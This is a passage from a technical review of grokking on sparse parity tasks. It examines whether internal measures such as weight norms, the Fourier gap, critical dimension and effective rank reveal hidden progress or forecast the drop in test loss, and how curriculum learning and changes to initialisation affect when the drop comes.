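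In principle, about 20 random examples are usually enough to identify the support of a (40, 3) parity, the problem in most of the experiments below. But even 1,000 examples are few for a learner that relies on gradients. Suppose a ReLU neuron has all 40 weights equal to 1 and a bias of -7, which is the best choice for k = 3. Its population gradient is about 0.006 at each relevant position and much smaller elsewhere. Averaging over 1,000 examples leaves a sampling error of about 0.012 in every entry, so the signal can't be distinguished from the errors at the 37 irrelevant positions. It would take about 20,000 examples for the signal to match the largest of those errors.

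Further passes over the same examples don't reduce these errors. Since networks grok with about 1,000 examples, they can't be relying only on the initial gradient of a typical neuron. A few neurons may start with unusually favourable weights, like the lucky neurons that Edelman and colleagues described.

Barak and colleagues also varied the weight decay. More weight decay let the network find the correct solution from smaller datasets, but too much stopped it from learning at all.

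Weight decay may help partly because of the hinge loss, which is zero on an example once $y f(x)$ reaches 1. If every training example reaches that point, the gradient vanishes, and SGD without weight decay stops changing the network, even if it hasn't found the support. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, which pushes $y f(x)$ back below 1 on some examples and makes the gradient nonzero again. This matters less in online training, because the network keeps making errors on new examples until it learns the rule.

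Weight decay may not be essential to grokking in general. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve, in which weight decay affects the delay and the final accuracy but doesn't determine whether grokking occurs. But that model doesn't have to learn which features matter, and the paper leaves ReLU networks learning sparse parity for future work.

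### A small subnetwork takes over

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied the internals of a network as it grokked a (40, 3) parity. They trained a two-layer ReLU network of width 1,000 on 1,000 examples, with the hinge loss, batches of 32, a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.01. They ran this five times with different random seeds for the training set and the network, but the same 100 test examples.

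Merrill and colleagues looked for the neurons that determine the network's predictions by ranking neurons by the size of their incoming weights and removing them one by one, smallest first. The *active subnetwork* is the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that gives the same prediction as the whole network on every input in a chosen set. They call its size the *effective sparsity*, so a lower number means a sparser network.

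The active subnetwork was large while the network fitted its training set. It shrank by orders of magnitude when the test loss fell, and ended with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons in the five runs. An observer can calculate its size from the training inputs alone, without test data or knowledge of the support.

The final sizes suggest how the network may compute the parity. Three bits have eight possible settings, so a network can use eight neurons, each of which responds to one setting. Merrill and colleagues also construct a version with six neurons. Four of them detect the four settings with label +1, and the other two share the settings with label -1. An even smaller solution exists. If X is the sum of the three relevant bits and σ is the ReLU function, then

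$$1 + 2\sigma(X-1) - \sigma(X+1) - \sigma(-X-1)$$

equals the parity exactly and needs only four neurons, one of which is constant. The trained networks didn't find it. Matching the number of neurons is weak evidence about what those neurons do, and Merrill and colleagues present the six- and eight-neuron explanation as speculation.

They then traced the final subnetwork backwards through training and measured its *faithfulness*, meaning how often its neurons alone gave the same prediction as the whole network on the test set. The subnetwork became faithful at the same time as test accuracy jumped. The remaining neurons became less faithful after the jump, even though there were more than 990 of them.

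The *norm* of a neuron, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, changed slightly earlier. Merrill and colleagues compared the average norm of neurons in the final subnetwork with the averages for all the other neurons and for a random group the same size as the subnetwork. The three averages were similar until shortly before the jump. Then the subnetwork's average grew rapidly while the other neurons' norms slowly decayed. In plots of individual neurons, those that dominated during memorisation grew a little and then died out, while those in the final subnetwork were inactive at first and then grew very rapidly. The main findings also held with a tenth of the weight decay and with k = 4.

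Merrill and colleagues describe this as competition between a dense subnetwork that fits the training set and a sparse one that generalises. They are cautious about calling the first phase memorisation because, in a separate experiment on addition, a Transformer scored above chance on new questions before it grokked. It had already learned that a + b equals b + a. Partly learning a parity gives no comparable gain in accuracy.

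### Before the jump, or with it?

Merrill and colleagues found that the subnetwork's norm grew just before the jump, but the active subnetwork shrank and became more faithful only during the jump itself. These results describe the jump well but provide little evidence of progress during the long plateau.

The norm and faithfulness measurements don't show that progress was absent. A neuron's norm can hide the change that matters. Suppose a neuron has 40 weights of magnitude 0.1. If its three relevant weights double and its 37 irrelevant weights shrink by 13%, its norm stays the same, even though the neuron is much closer to finding the support. Faithfulness can also miss progress, because it depends only on the signs of the outputs. A subnetwork could already be pushing every output in the right direction, but too weakly to decide any prediction.

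The small test set also makes the exact order of events uncertain. At chance level, accuracy on 100 examples has a standard error of five percentage points, so an early rise from 50% to 53% would be indistinguishable from noise in a single run. Some changes that seem to come slightly before the jump in accuracy may have happened as it began.

The norm comparison also requires hindsight, because it depends on knowing which neurons will form the final subnetwork. The size of the active subnetwork can be measured without hindsight, but it gave no early warning.

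### Which part of the network lags?

Chou and colleagues divide a network into a *representation* and a *readout*. In a two-layer network, the representation of an input is the list of hidden-neuron outputs, and the readout is the layer of weights that combines them into a prediction. Grokking could occur because the representation develops late, or because the readout fails to use a representation that is already good.

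The **critical dimension** measures how easily a readout could separate the two classes. Chou and colleagues take the representations of 30 examples from each class and project them onto random subspaces. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions in which a flat boundary still separates the classes at least half the time. A lower value indicates a better representation. A classical result by Cover implies that separating 60 points with random labels takes about 30 dimensions, so a representation with no information about the label should score about 30.

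**Alignment** measures whether examples with the same label have similar representations. Under simplifying assumptions, including a frozen representation and a squared loss, it is proportional to how fast a new readout's loss would initially fall, apart from a correction for scale. Chou and colleagues subtract the alignment of test examples from that of training examples. A large positive difference means that updates to the readout favour the training examples.

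A **linear probe** is a new readout trained with strong weight decay on the network's frozen representation. If the probe does much better on test examples than the network, the network's own readout is at fault. Chou and colleagues use linear probes mainly to diagnose problems in networks trained on images.

In their (40, 3) parity experiments, they trained a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,200 examples and a one-block Transformer with 128 attention heads on 1,000 examples, each with three random seeds. They also trained versions that did not grok, using 5,000 examples and changing some other settings.

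They found that in both architectures, the critical dimension began to fall gradually before test accuracy rose. Across parity and two other tasks, each with both architectures, roughly 20% to 80% of the total fall on training examples came before test accuracy rose. On test examples, the range was about 5% to 50%. The representations of each class also became more compact and occupied fewer dimensions.

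The difference in alignment typically peaked after the network had fitted its training set but before test accuracy rose, then shrank. It was much smaller in the versions that did not grok. Chou and colleagues conclude that the readout adapts quickly to the training examples, while the representation takes longer to become useful for new ones. This contradicts a strict version of the *lazy-to-rich* account of grokking, in which the representation stays nearly fixed until generalisation begins.

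The figures for test examples are better evidence of hidden progress than those for training examples. A network can separate its training examples by memorising them, without learning anything about the support, so memorisation alone may explain a falling critical dimension on training examples, but it can't explain one on test examples.

For parity, Chou and colleagues date the start of the jump to when smoothed test accuracy passes 60%, so the period before it includes the rise from 50% to 60%. In the earlier disjoint-PolyNet example with three blocks of 100 bits, accuracy doesn't reach 60% until the relevant weights have grown ninefold and almost 90% of the training time has passed. Part of the early improvement in the representation may therefore have come when above-chance accuracy would already have been measurable on a large test set.

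The evidence from the parity Transformer is thin, because only one of its three runs clearly grokked. The claim about the readout also has a problem in both architectures, because alignment depends on the representations and the labels, not on the readout's weights. A difference between training and test alignment therefore shows that the representation organises the training examples better than new ones. The difference makes a biased readout likely, but it doesn't measure how fast the readout is changing.

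### Do the online measures still work?

Barak and colleagues reported training curves for their fixed-dataset runs, but not the internal measures they had recorded in their online runs. We can still infer from the reasoning behind those measures which ones should carry over to a fixed dataset.

Comparing the weights on relevant and irrelevant bits still makes sense, because a network that computes the parity must respond mainly to the relevant bits, whatever data it trained on. The comparison must be neuron by neuron, since only a handful of the 1,000 neurons may matter in the end. Neither Merrill and colleagues nor Chou and colleagues report this comparison, so we lack the most direct check for hidden progress in these runs.

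The Fourier gap is less informative when the network memorises its training set first, because it describes the population gradient, while a network trained on a fixed dataset follows the gradient averaged over its training examples. Once the network fits those examples, the training gradient can be close to zero even if the population gradient still points clearly towards the support.

Weight movement loses almost all its justification as a progress measure, because sampling errors that would partly cancel in online training accumulate when every pass over the training set repeats them. In the neuron described above, the error in a typical irrelevant entry was nearly twice the signal, so the weight that had moved furthest would probably be irrelevant.

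Comparing against a run on random labels doesn't solve this problem, although it does isolate the effect of noise in online training. A network with about 42,000 weights and biases can memorise 1,000 random labels, and its weights will move a long way in the process. A difference between the two runs could then reflect how hard each set of labels is to memorise.

Weight decay is a further problem, as it was in Lin and Wang's experiments. With the settings Chou and colleagues used for their two-layer network, it would shrink the contribution of the initial weights to less than 1% of its original size after roughly 190 of the 2,000 passes through the data.

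Lin and Wang also tried a *restricted loss*, a type of measure other researchers developed for modular addition. It recalculates the loss using only the components of the network's computation that belong to the correct solution. The restricted loss began to fall about 50 passes before the ordinary test loss, on plateaus that lasted at least 5,000 passes. This early change is real, but it comes very late compared with the gradual progress seen in online training.

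### Why weight norm means something different

In online training without weight decay, weight movement beyond what noise would produce suggests that the network has found a signal. On a fixed dataset with weight decay, the total weight norm changes for several reasons at once: weights grow to fit individual examples, weight decay shrinks them, and a few useful neurons grow.

These changes can have opposite effects on the total norm. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons, each with a norm of 1, so the total norm is about 32. If eight useful neurons grow to a norm of 5 while the other 992 shrink to 0.5, the total falls to about 21, even though the norm of the part that solves the task grows fivefold. The total norm and the subnetwork norm of Merrill and colleagues can therefore move in opposite directions.

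Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, measured the total weight norm when networks generalised on sparse parity. With the task and weight decay fixed, varying the learning rate fourfold changed this norm by only about 3%, but changed the time to generalise about fourfold. The norm did depend on weight decay and the amount of training data.

Within one training setup, then, the distance between the current norm and its usual value at generalisation might indicate how much training remains. But an observer would need earlier runs to find that value, and new ones after changing the dataset size or weight decay. Even then, a lower norm would not prove that the network had learned the rule. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) gives examples from two other problems, sparse signal recovery and low-rank matrix factorisation,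 in which weight decay alone abruptly changes the test error but the model still doesn't generalise.

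## How well do the measures predict when the drop will come?

Barak and colleagues describe progress measures as "predictive of the time to successful convergence". Most of the evidence so far supports the weaker claim that some quantity changes while accuracy is still flat. Such a quantity may change in the same way in fast and slow runs. Even if it changes differently, it may not predict how many steps a new run has left.

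### What counts as a prediction

A few runs and a comparison with noise, such as training on random labels, are enough to show that a measure changes before the drop.

To show that a measure ranks runs by convergence time, an experimenter needs many runs with the same settings and has to read the measure at the same step in each. Otherwise the step count alone can make the measure look predictive. Suppose runs take 10,000 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000, and someone picks a random moment in each run. A straight-line fit on the number of steps so far explains about 89% of the variation in the number of steps remaining, without using any information from inside the network. Any quantity that rises at the same rate in every run would predict just as well. Reading the measure at a fixed step removes this advantage, because the step count is then the same for every run.

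A forecasting rule has to predict the time left in runs that were not used to design it. Its error should be smaller than that of a guess based only on elapsed steps, such as the average time left among earlier runs that were still unsolved at that point. The error should be measured in steps, because R² (the share of variation explained) depends on how much the runs differ. If every run takes between 9,900 and 10,100 steps, a constant guess of 10,000 is never off by more than about 1%, but it explains none of the variation.

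If the forecast is an alarm, its lead time means little unless false alarms are also counted, because an alarm that goes off at the first step of every run has the longest possible lead time and never misses a drop. The clearest false alarms come from runs that never solve the task, so a test has to include some of these. They can be runs trained on random labels or real parity runs that fail within their step limit.

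| Claim | What a test needs | What Barak and colleagues provide |
|---|---|---|
| The measure changes before the drop | A few runs and a comparison with noise | Plots of the Fourier gap, the relevant weights and the weight movement |
| The measure ranks runs | Many runs, read at the same step | Evidence that the initial weights largely determine the ranking |
| The measure forecasts the drop | New runs, errors in steps and a comparison with elapsed steps | Close bounds on the time left in the disjoint-PolyNet |

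Barak and colleagues found that convergence time depends mainly on the initial weights, so good forecasts are possible in principle even at the first step. To be useful, a forecast must have a smaller error than the spread of convergence times across all runs. The smallest error possible at the first step is roughly the spread across runs that share their initial weights, because the random batches are still to come.

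The disjoint-PolyNet meets the standard for a forecast only in theory, when the gradients are exact and the observer knows the support. Even then, a small error in measuring the relevant weights causes a larger forecast error as k grows. If all the relevant weights are equal, a 1% error in their size causes an error of about (k − 2)% in the predicted time left, which is 1% for k = 3 and 6% for k = 8.

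### A close fit to finished runs

In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used statistics of the weights to compare fast and slow parity runs. They trained 40 networks on a (40, 3) task with different random seeds. Each network had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and trained on a fixed set of 1,000 examples, with batches of 32 and weight decay of 0.01. One sentence in the paper describes the label as the AND of three bits, which would be a much easier task, but the list of settings presents the experiment as a replication of Barak and colleagues' parity work.

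At each checkpoint, Hu and colleagues computed 14 general statistics of the weights, none of which requires knowing the support. The statistics included the average size of the weights, their mean and variance, a measure of their sparsity, and several summaries of the weight matrices' singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions.

They then fitted a *hidden Markov model* to the sequences of statistics. This model assumes that a run is in one of a few hidden states, each with its own typical range of statistics, and that the next state depends only on the current one. The fitted model assigns every checkpoint to a state, so each run becomes a sequence of states. The best model for parity had six states.

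Runs that generalised quickly went directly from state 2 to state 5, while slow runs went through state 0 first. The weight norm rose during the move from state 2 to state 0 and fell during the direct move to state 5. Hu and colleagues call state 0 a *detour state* because some runs skip it and time spent there is associated with later convergence.

Finally, they used linear regression to relate convergence time to the share of checkpoints that a run spent in each state. They counted a run as converged when it reached 90% validation accuracy. For parity, R² was 0.961. The six shares must add up to 1, so the regression has five free predictors. With 40 runs, five random predictors would give an average R² of about 0.13, so the fit is far too good to be an accident of the small sample. On two image-recognition tasks where every run followed the same path, the same method gave R² values of only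 0.094 and 0.049, no better than chance.

The regression does not forecast convergence, as Hu and colleagues state: "we are not forecasting when a model will converge from earlier timesteps". The shares depend on the whole run, including anything recorded after the network solved the task. If all runs are recorded for the same length of time, this can make the result partly circular. Suppose a network enters a final state as soon as it solves the task, and each recording has 1,000 checkpoints. A run that converges at checkpoint 300 spends 70% of its time in the final state, and one that converges at checkpoint 600 spends 40%. The share then gives the convergence time exactly, but it can be calculated only after the recording ends.

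The data preparation also uses information from later in training. Hu and colleagues rescaled each statistic using its mean and variance over up to the first 1,000 checkpoints of the same run, so the rescaled value at checkpoint 10 can depend on the statistic's value at checkpoint 900. They set aside 20% of the runs, but used them to choose the number of states, not to test the regression.

The fork between states 0 and 5 is more promising than the R² because it comes early, right after the network memorises its training set. To make a proper forecast, researchers could fit the map and the regression on 30 runs, rescale the other ten using averages from those 30, and predict the ten runs' convergence times from their first few checkpoints alone. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that early differences between a few seeds could help researchers judge a training setup before any run has finished.

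A rule based on the weight norm might not work outside this setup, though. On modular addition, where a network learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, the norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations on the fastest path. Runs where it fell less (0.59) or more (2.08) were slower. Online parity training has no memorisation phase, so it has no equivalent moment at which to measure the norm.

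### Predicting whether a network will learn

Theory has been better at predicting whether a network can learn a parity than when it will. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* predicts which combinations of dataset size and noise let a two-layer ReLU network of width 512 learn a (35, 4) parity. In the paper's experiments, training used the whole training set at every step and added random noise directly to the weights.

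The full problem is hard to solve because each neuron's best weights depend on all the others. The theory replaces these interactions with their average, so each neuron responds only to the combined output of a typical network. The penalty on large weights keeps a neuron unaligned with the parity, while fitting the data pushes it to align. With little data or a lot of noise, the penalty dominates and the network learns nothing. Past a critical point, the unaligned state becomes unstable and alignment rises abruptly. At the noise level used to compare dataset sizes, 100 examples were too few for this task and 1,000 were enough.

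The basic theory approximately predicts the start of learning, but it makes the boundary too gradual and the error after it too high. Averaging over neurons hides the fact that only 9 of the 512 neurons in the trained networks became strongly correlated with the parity. A refined version lets the penalty differ between input positions. If a position helps to predict the label, its weights grow, the penalty on them falls, and they can grow further. With this feedback, the theory closely matches the boundary between success and failure across the grid of dataset sizes and noise levels. It also reproduces the surprising finding that moderate noise lets the network learn from less data than very little noise does.

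The refinement also means that, with unlimited data, adding irrelevant input bits no longer lowers the highest tolerable noise level. The paper proves that the square of this level shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$ in the refined theory, compared with $1/\sqrt{nk}$ in the basic one. The proof assumes that a small difference between relevant and irrelevant weights has already appeared, so it does not explain how long that difference takes to form.

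This prediction about parity learning covers a range of settings, but it describes the state that the weights settle into after very long training. The paper states that its theory is static and that the feedback describes how the equations reach their solution, not how a network trains. One network on the successful side of the boundary could need a thousand steps and another a million, and the theory would not distinguish between them. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, discussed earlier, comes closer to predicting timing, since its learning curves and a neural network's began to rise at similar times.

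Predicting whether a network will learn can still help forecast when the drop will come, because it identifies runs in which no drop is coming, where any alarm would be false.

### A long lead but a poor forecast

A study of other grokking tasks shows how far apart the first and third claims can be. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) trained small Transformers on nine tasks with 20 seeds each. Three were multiplication modulo a prime, and the other six used finite groups, which are systems of operations that can be combined, such as the rearrangements of five objects.

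The study measured how closely the neurons in one layer matched. For each neuron, Sivasankar averaged the activation over all inputs with the same correct answer and split the resulting pattern into its basic components, as a sound can be split into frequencies. The measure counts how many neurons share the same strongest component, on a scale where 0 is the chance level and 1 means they all do. A network counted as "synchronised" when the measure reached 0.5 and stayed there for 500 steps.

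On most tasks, synchronisation usually came before grokking. Memorisation also came before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, and on average it came earlier than synchronisation. Any quantity that changes while a network fits its training set will therefore change long before grokking, whether or not it is related to the rule. Memorisation time also can't be used to predict which run will grok first here, because Sivasankar saved the networks every 100 steps, and all the runs on a given task had memorised their training set by the same checkpoint.

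Synchronisation time did only slightly better. Its rank correlation with grokking time, pooled over the tasks, was 0.18. If we treat this as an ordinary correlation, using synchronisation time to forecast grokking time would reduce the typical error by less than 2%. The table shows four of the nine tasks.

| Task | Spread of grokking times (steps) | Spread of the gap between synchronisation and grokking (steps) | Rank correlation |
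|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrangements of five objects | 1,142 | 1,518 | 0.53 |
| Symmetries of a 16-sided polygon | 3,377 | 3,267 | 0.17 |
| Addition of pairs, modulo 8 and 9 | 208 | 816 | -0.16 |
| Multiplication modulo 97 | 549 | 1,110 | -0.08 |

The second column shows the typical error from predicting the task's average grokking time for every run. The third shows the typical error from waiting for synchronisation and then adding the average gap. On the task with pairs, using this internal measure makes the error about four times as large. Predicting the average time gave the smaller error on eight of the nine tasks, and on the ninth, the polygon task, the difference was tiny.

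The paper's first version made two stronger claims that Sivasankar later withdrew. It called synchronisation a causal precursor of grokking and the earliest available predictor of when the network's solution forms. The causal claim rested on an experiment that changed the weight decay after synchronisation but never changed synchronisation itself. The original significance test was also faulty, because the shuffled data it used for comparison showed almost no variation.

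The warning about memorisation applies to parity networks that train on a fixed dataset. For example, a fall in the critical dimension that Chou and colleagues measured does not count as a forecast just because it starts early. Online parity training has no memorisation phase, so the warning does not apply there, but it has a similar problem. Noise alone makes weight movement rise before the drop, so the comparison with random labels matters.

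The low correlation may not carry over to online parity. Sivasankar suggests that grokking time depends partly on how quickly weight decay removes the memorised solution, which a measure of agreement between neurons cannot detect. A network trained online has no memorised solution to remove, so its convergence time may be easier to forecast. These tasks can't show how much easier, because their architecture, optimiser and measure all differ from those in the parity experiments.

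In 59 of 60 networks trained on multiplication, the structure became visible earlier when Sivasankar listed the answers in an order that matched the mathematics of the task than when they were in numerical or random order. The activations and the measure were the same for every ordering. A measure can therefore stay flat because the observer is looking at the wrong combination of variables. Knowing the support gives an observer the same kind of advantage on parity.

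### When to read a measure

Forecasts often need a target level, such as the value a measure usually has when the network starts to generalise. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, shows why taking this value from fully trained networks can lead to errors.

Truong studied *effective rank*, which measures how many directions a weight matrix uses substantially. A matrix that uses ten directions equally has an effective rank of ten. In networks trained with ordinary weight decay, effective rank continued to fall long after grokking. On a parity task, it was about 23 when the network began to generalise and about 3 at the end of training. On modular addition, it fell from 37 to 18.

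The parity network had already solved the task at rank 23, although finished networks have rank 3. An observer who expected the drop at rank 3 would therefore predict it too late. In Truong's main experiments on modular arithmetic, which held the total weight norm fixed, the rank settled near its final value at least 10,000 steps after grokking.

How much of the fall comes before grokking also depends on the network. On modular arithmetic, a Transformer had completed 87% of the fall by the time it grokked. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network, reduced this to 25%. A two-layer network had completed 66%. These figures come from a small number of seeds, but they suggest that a threshold that gives an early warning for one architecture could give a late one for another.

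Truong's audit also shows how unreliable correlations from a few settings can be. On modular addition, the rank correlation between the weight norm and the time at which the effective rank settled was 0.95 across five values of the norm, but only 0.29 across nine. Much of the evidence on parity comes from single plots and small sets of runs, which are even weaker support for a claim about timing.

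### The missing experiment

Researchers have begun to study early warnings for grokking more rigorously. Truong describes one 2026 study that distinguishes runs that will grok from those that will not, and reports the tradeoff between false alarms and lead time at different thresholds. Another uses a power law to relate the lead time of a loss-surface measure to the overall timescale. For sparse parity, no published study appears to give lead times, false-alarm rates or forecast errors on new runs.

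The gap extends beyond parity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, reports that nearly all evidence for early-warning signals is retrospective. Researchers usually work out how a finished network solves its task, design a measure from that, and apply it to saved checkpoints. The survey concludes that such signals need testing on outcomes nobody has seen yet. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly says that theories of abrupt learning should predict both when the visible jump will happen and the curve of hidden progress before it.

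Running this test on parity should take little compute, since Barak and colleagues have already trained a thousand networks per setting in some experiments. An experimenter could train 500 networks online on a (50, 3) parity and record the weight movement every 100 steps. For each recording time, they would fit a rule that estimates the time left before the drop from the weight movement. They would then fix the rules and test them on 500 new networks, comparing them with a rule that uses only elapsed steps. Further runs on random labels would give the false alarm rate. Runs that reach the step limit unsolved should stay in the analysis as runs of unknown length, because removing them would make the network's behaviour look more regular than it is.

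Weight movement would probably be a poor predictor of the drop until the drift at the relevant positions stands out from the noise. By then, the observer may be able to identify those positions and track their weights instead. In the disjoint-PolyNet, these weights determine the time left much more closely. The experiment would measure how many steps remain in an ordinary network when this switch becomes possible, and how much it improves the forecast.

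## Has anyone tested hidden progress by intervening on parity training?

A measure could predict the drop perfectly without helping to cause it. Testing whether it helps cause the drop requires changing the measure partway through the plateau, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the drop comes earlier or later. No published study appears to have done this for a sparse parity. Researchers have changed the inputs, initial weights, gradients and labels, and some of these changes shifted the timing of the drop a lot, but each also altered other things that could have caused the shift.

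### What there is to change

Theory alone shows that weight movement can indicate progress but cannot cause it. Each step of plain SGD depends only on the current weights and the next batch, not on the initial weights. If two networks reach identical weights from different starting points, their weight movements differ, but their expected remaining time to the drop is the same. Adding a large number to one irrelevant weight would sharply increase weight movement but probably delay the drop, because the network would have one more irrelevant weight to overcome.

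A small change to the relevant weights that doesn't affect accuracy would be more informative than setting them to their final values, which would bring on the drop at once because they are part of the solution. In the disjoint-PolyNet with k = 3 and blocks of 100 bits, each relevant weight is 2 halfway through training, and the time left is 0.5. Raising the three weights to 2.5 shortens the time left to 0.4, while accuracy stays at 50.2%. If a similar change also brought the drop forward in an ordinary network without affecting accuracy, and equal changes to irrelevant weights did not bring it forward, the experiment would show that the relevant weights' growth on the plateau helps determine when the drop happens.

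Barak and colleagues propose the Fourier gap as the cause, and it is the hardest of the three to change in isolation. It is a property of the gradient, which depends on the weights, inputs, labels and activation, and changing any of these also changes something else. One fairly clean option is to leave the weights alone and rescale the gradient at the relevant positions. In the disjoint-PolyNet, doubling those entries at every step would halve the time left until the drop, and setting them to zero would prevent it.

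### Biased inputs

An experimenter can strengthen the early signal by choosing inputs whose bits are usually +1. In *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) train a network on such inputs first and then switch to uniformly random ones. Presenting easier examples before harder ones is called *curriculum learning*.

Let p be the probability that a bit is +1, and let μ = 2p − 1 be its average. The bits are still independent, so the average of a product of m different bits is $\mu^m$. For a relevant bit $x_i$, the product $y x_i$ contains k − 1 bits, because $x_i$ cancels. The covariance between the label and the bit is therefore

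$$\mathbb{E}[y x_i] - \mathbb{E}[y]\,\mathbb{E}[x_i] = \mu^{k-1} - \mu^{k+1}$$

For an irrelevant bit, both terms of the covariance equal $\mu^{k+1}$, so the covariance is zero. With uniform inputs, μ is zero, so for k of 2 or more the relevant bits also have zero covariance with the label. With p = 39/40 and k = 20, the covariance is 0.037, a correlation of about 0.13. The sampling error of a correlation in a batch of 1,024 examples is about 0.03, so even one batch is enough to detect it clearly.

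Cornacchia and Mossel tested this on a parity of 20 bits among 100, using a two-layer ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons, batches of 1,024 and the square loss. Without a curriculum, the network had learned nothing useful after 25,000 epochs. When trained to convergence on inputs with p = 39/40 and then on uniform inputs, it learned the parity within 16,000 epochs in total. Its error on uniform test inputs stayed at 50% throughout the first phase and fell quickly after the switch.

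This plateau lasted as long as the first phase, so the experimenters could choose its length. When they moved the bias towards 1/2 gradually instead of all at once, the test error fell slowly, with no plateau.

A second experiment varied the strength of the bias, using a parity of 10 bits among 100 and ten runs per setting. Training was faster when p was close to 0 or 1, and took more than 100,000 steps when p was near 1/2. The formula fits this pattern, since for k = 10 the covariance falls from 0.074 at p = 0.95 to 0.0015 at p = 0.75 and 0.0000005 at p = 0.6. The bias mainly affected the first phase, while the time needed after the switch varied only modestly, as expected if the network finds the support in the first phase and learns how to combine the relevant bits in the second.

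Training also took more than 100,000 steps at the most extreme settings, p = 0.001 and p = 0.999. The stopping rule may partly explain this. The first phase ended when training error fell below 0.01, and at these settings about 99.01% of labels are +1. If error means the share of wrong answers, a network that always output +1 would have met this threshold immediately, without finding any of the relevant bits.

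The paper's theory follows the same two stages. Cornacchia and Mossel prove that for even k, one large biased batch is enough for the first layer to identify the support, and the second layer can then learn the parity from uniform inputs. With a specially designed loss, the total computation is about $n^3k^8$, up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on the target error. The exponent of n doesn't grow with k, so the method avoids the usual query bound, which applies to uniform inputs.

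These experiments provide good evidence that changes to the weights can determine whether a drop occurs, even while accuracy on uniform test inputs remains at chance. They are weaker evidence about the cause of the drop in ordinary training, because the bias also makes the task easier. With p = 39/40 and k = 20, about 91% of inputs have at most one relevant bit equal to -1. On those inputs the label is a linear function of the bits, so the network can learn most of the answers before it can compute a parity. Progress in the first phase is also visible in the training loss. It is hidden only from a test on uniform inputs, which have about ten relevant bits equal to -1.

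Cornacchia and Mossel reported neither the Fourier gap nor the relevant weights during these runs, so the experiments don't show which of the changes from the first phase matter. A useful control would train the network on a parity with a different support in the first phase. If the drop then did not come early, general preparation of the network could not explain the early drop in the original runs.

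Their theory includes a version of that control, using a *Hamming mixture*, a function that equals the parity of one set of bits when the share of +1 bits is below a threshold, and the parity of a second, separate set when it is above. In a first phase with few +1 bits, the network therefore learns only about the first set. They prove that for any curriculum with a fixed number of steps, noisy gradient descent fails to learn some Hamming mixture in polynomial time if the second set grows with n. This supports the idea that the biased phase helps by revealing which bits determine the label.

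### Changing the initial weights

Abbe and colleagues changed the initial weights and measured the gradient signal, but they studied the parity of all n bits. Every position is relevant in that task, so there is no Fourier gap between relevant and irrelevant positions. The question there is whether the gradient contains any signal at all.

They measure this with the *gradient alignment*, the average squared distance between the population gradient for the true labels and the one for random labels. With the correlation loss, the gradient for random labels is zero, so the measure is simply the squared size of the true gradient. They prove that if the alignment is at most ε, and stays that small when Gaussian noise is added to the initial weights, then the accuracy of noisy gradient descent after T steps is at most

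$$\frac12 + \frac{T\sqrt{\epsilon}}{2\tau}$$

where τ is the size of the noise in each gradient step. With $\epsilon = 10^{-12}$ and τ = 0.01, for example, a thousand steps cannot bring the accuracy above 55%. This theorem covers any yes-or-no task and any network with a linear output layer, so it connects a measured signal directly to a failure to learn. It doesn't guarantee that a network with a larger alignment will learn.

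Abbe and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on the parity of 50 bits, using the hinge loss, batches of 64 and seven random seeds. They initialized the weights with random signs, added Gaussian noise, and rescaled the weights to keep the total variance entering each neuron constant. Accuracy after training fell as the noise grew. The networks still learned something when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2, but the same noise levels prevented learning on parities of more bits. The pattern was the same with fresh examples and with a fixed dataset.

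Adding enough noise also reduced the gradient alignment, which was calculated for a single ReLU neuron with up to 40 inputs. With random signs, the alignment appeared to shrink like a power of the number of inputs, whereas with heavy noise or purely Gaussian weights it shrank much faster. The results for small amounts of noise were less clear. This is unusually direct evidence, because the same change weakened a measured signal and prevented learning. But the measurements come from a single neuron at or near initialisation, and the learning results come from a much larger network.

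Other changes to the random signs also stopped the networks from learning, such as setting a half, a third or a fifth of the weights to zero. In a two-layer network, this is because the population gradient for a neuron's first-layer weights is exactly zero when the neuron has zero weight on at least two bits. The gradient for the weight on any one bit is the correlation between the neuron's on/off function and the product of all the other bits. That product always includes at least one of the zero-weight bits, which is independent of everything else and averages to zero, so the correlation is zero. With 50 inputs and a fifth of the weights set to zero, almost every neuron has at least two such bits.

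Edelman and colleagues found that the same change has the opposite effect on sparse parities. At a relevant position, the product then contains only k − 1 bits, so a neuron can ignore many irrelevant bits and keep its signal. Networks can also learn small sparse parities starting from random signs or Gaussian weights.

Even so, the particular initial weights largely determined the convergence time in Barak and colleagues' sparse parity experiments. In effect, changing the starting point moved the drop. If starting points with a larger Fourier gap consistently led to earlier drops, the gap would be more convincing as a cause, but Barak and colleagues did not report that comparison.

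### Training one layer at a time

Another way to test the gradient signal is to remove it, as layer-by-layer training does in some networks. The first layer trains alone with a temporary output attached, and then its weights stay fixed while the next layer trains.

A small network of squaring neurons shows what happens. Let its output be

$$f(x) = \big((a x_1 + x_2)^2 + (x_3 + x_4)^2\big)^2$$

and let the label be the product of the four bits. Expanding the inner squares gives a constant plus $2a x_1 x_2 + 2 x_3 x_4$. Squaring that sum produces the term $8a\,x_1x_2x_3x_4$, so the average of label times output is 8a. Under the correlation loss, the gradient at a is therefore -8, and training increases a.

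Suppose the first layer trains alone, with a temporary output that only adds the two inner squares. No term contains more than two bits, so the average of label times output is zero for every value of a. The population gradient at a is therefore also zero, even though the inputs, labels and first-layer weights are the same as before and the full network can still represent the parity.

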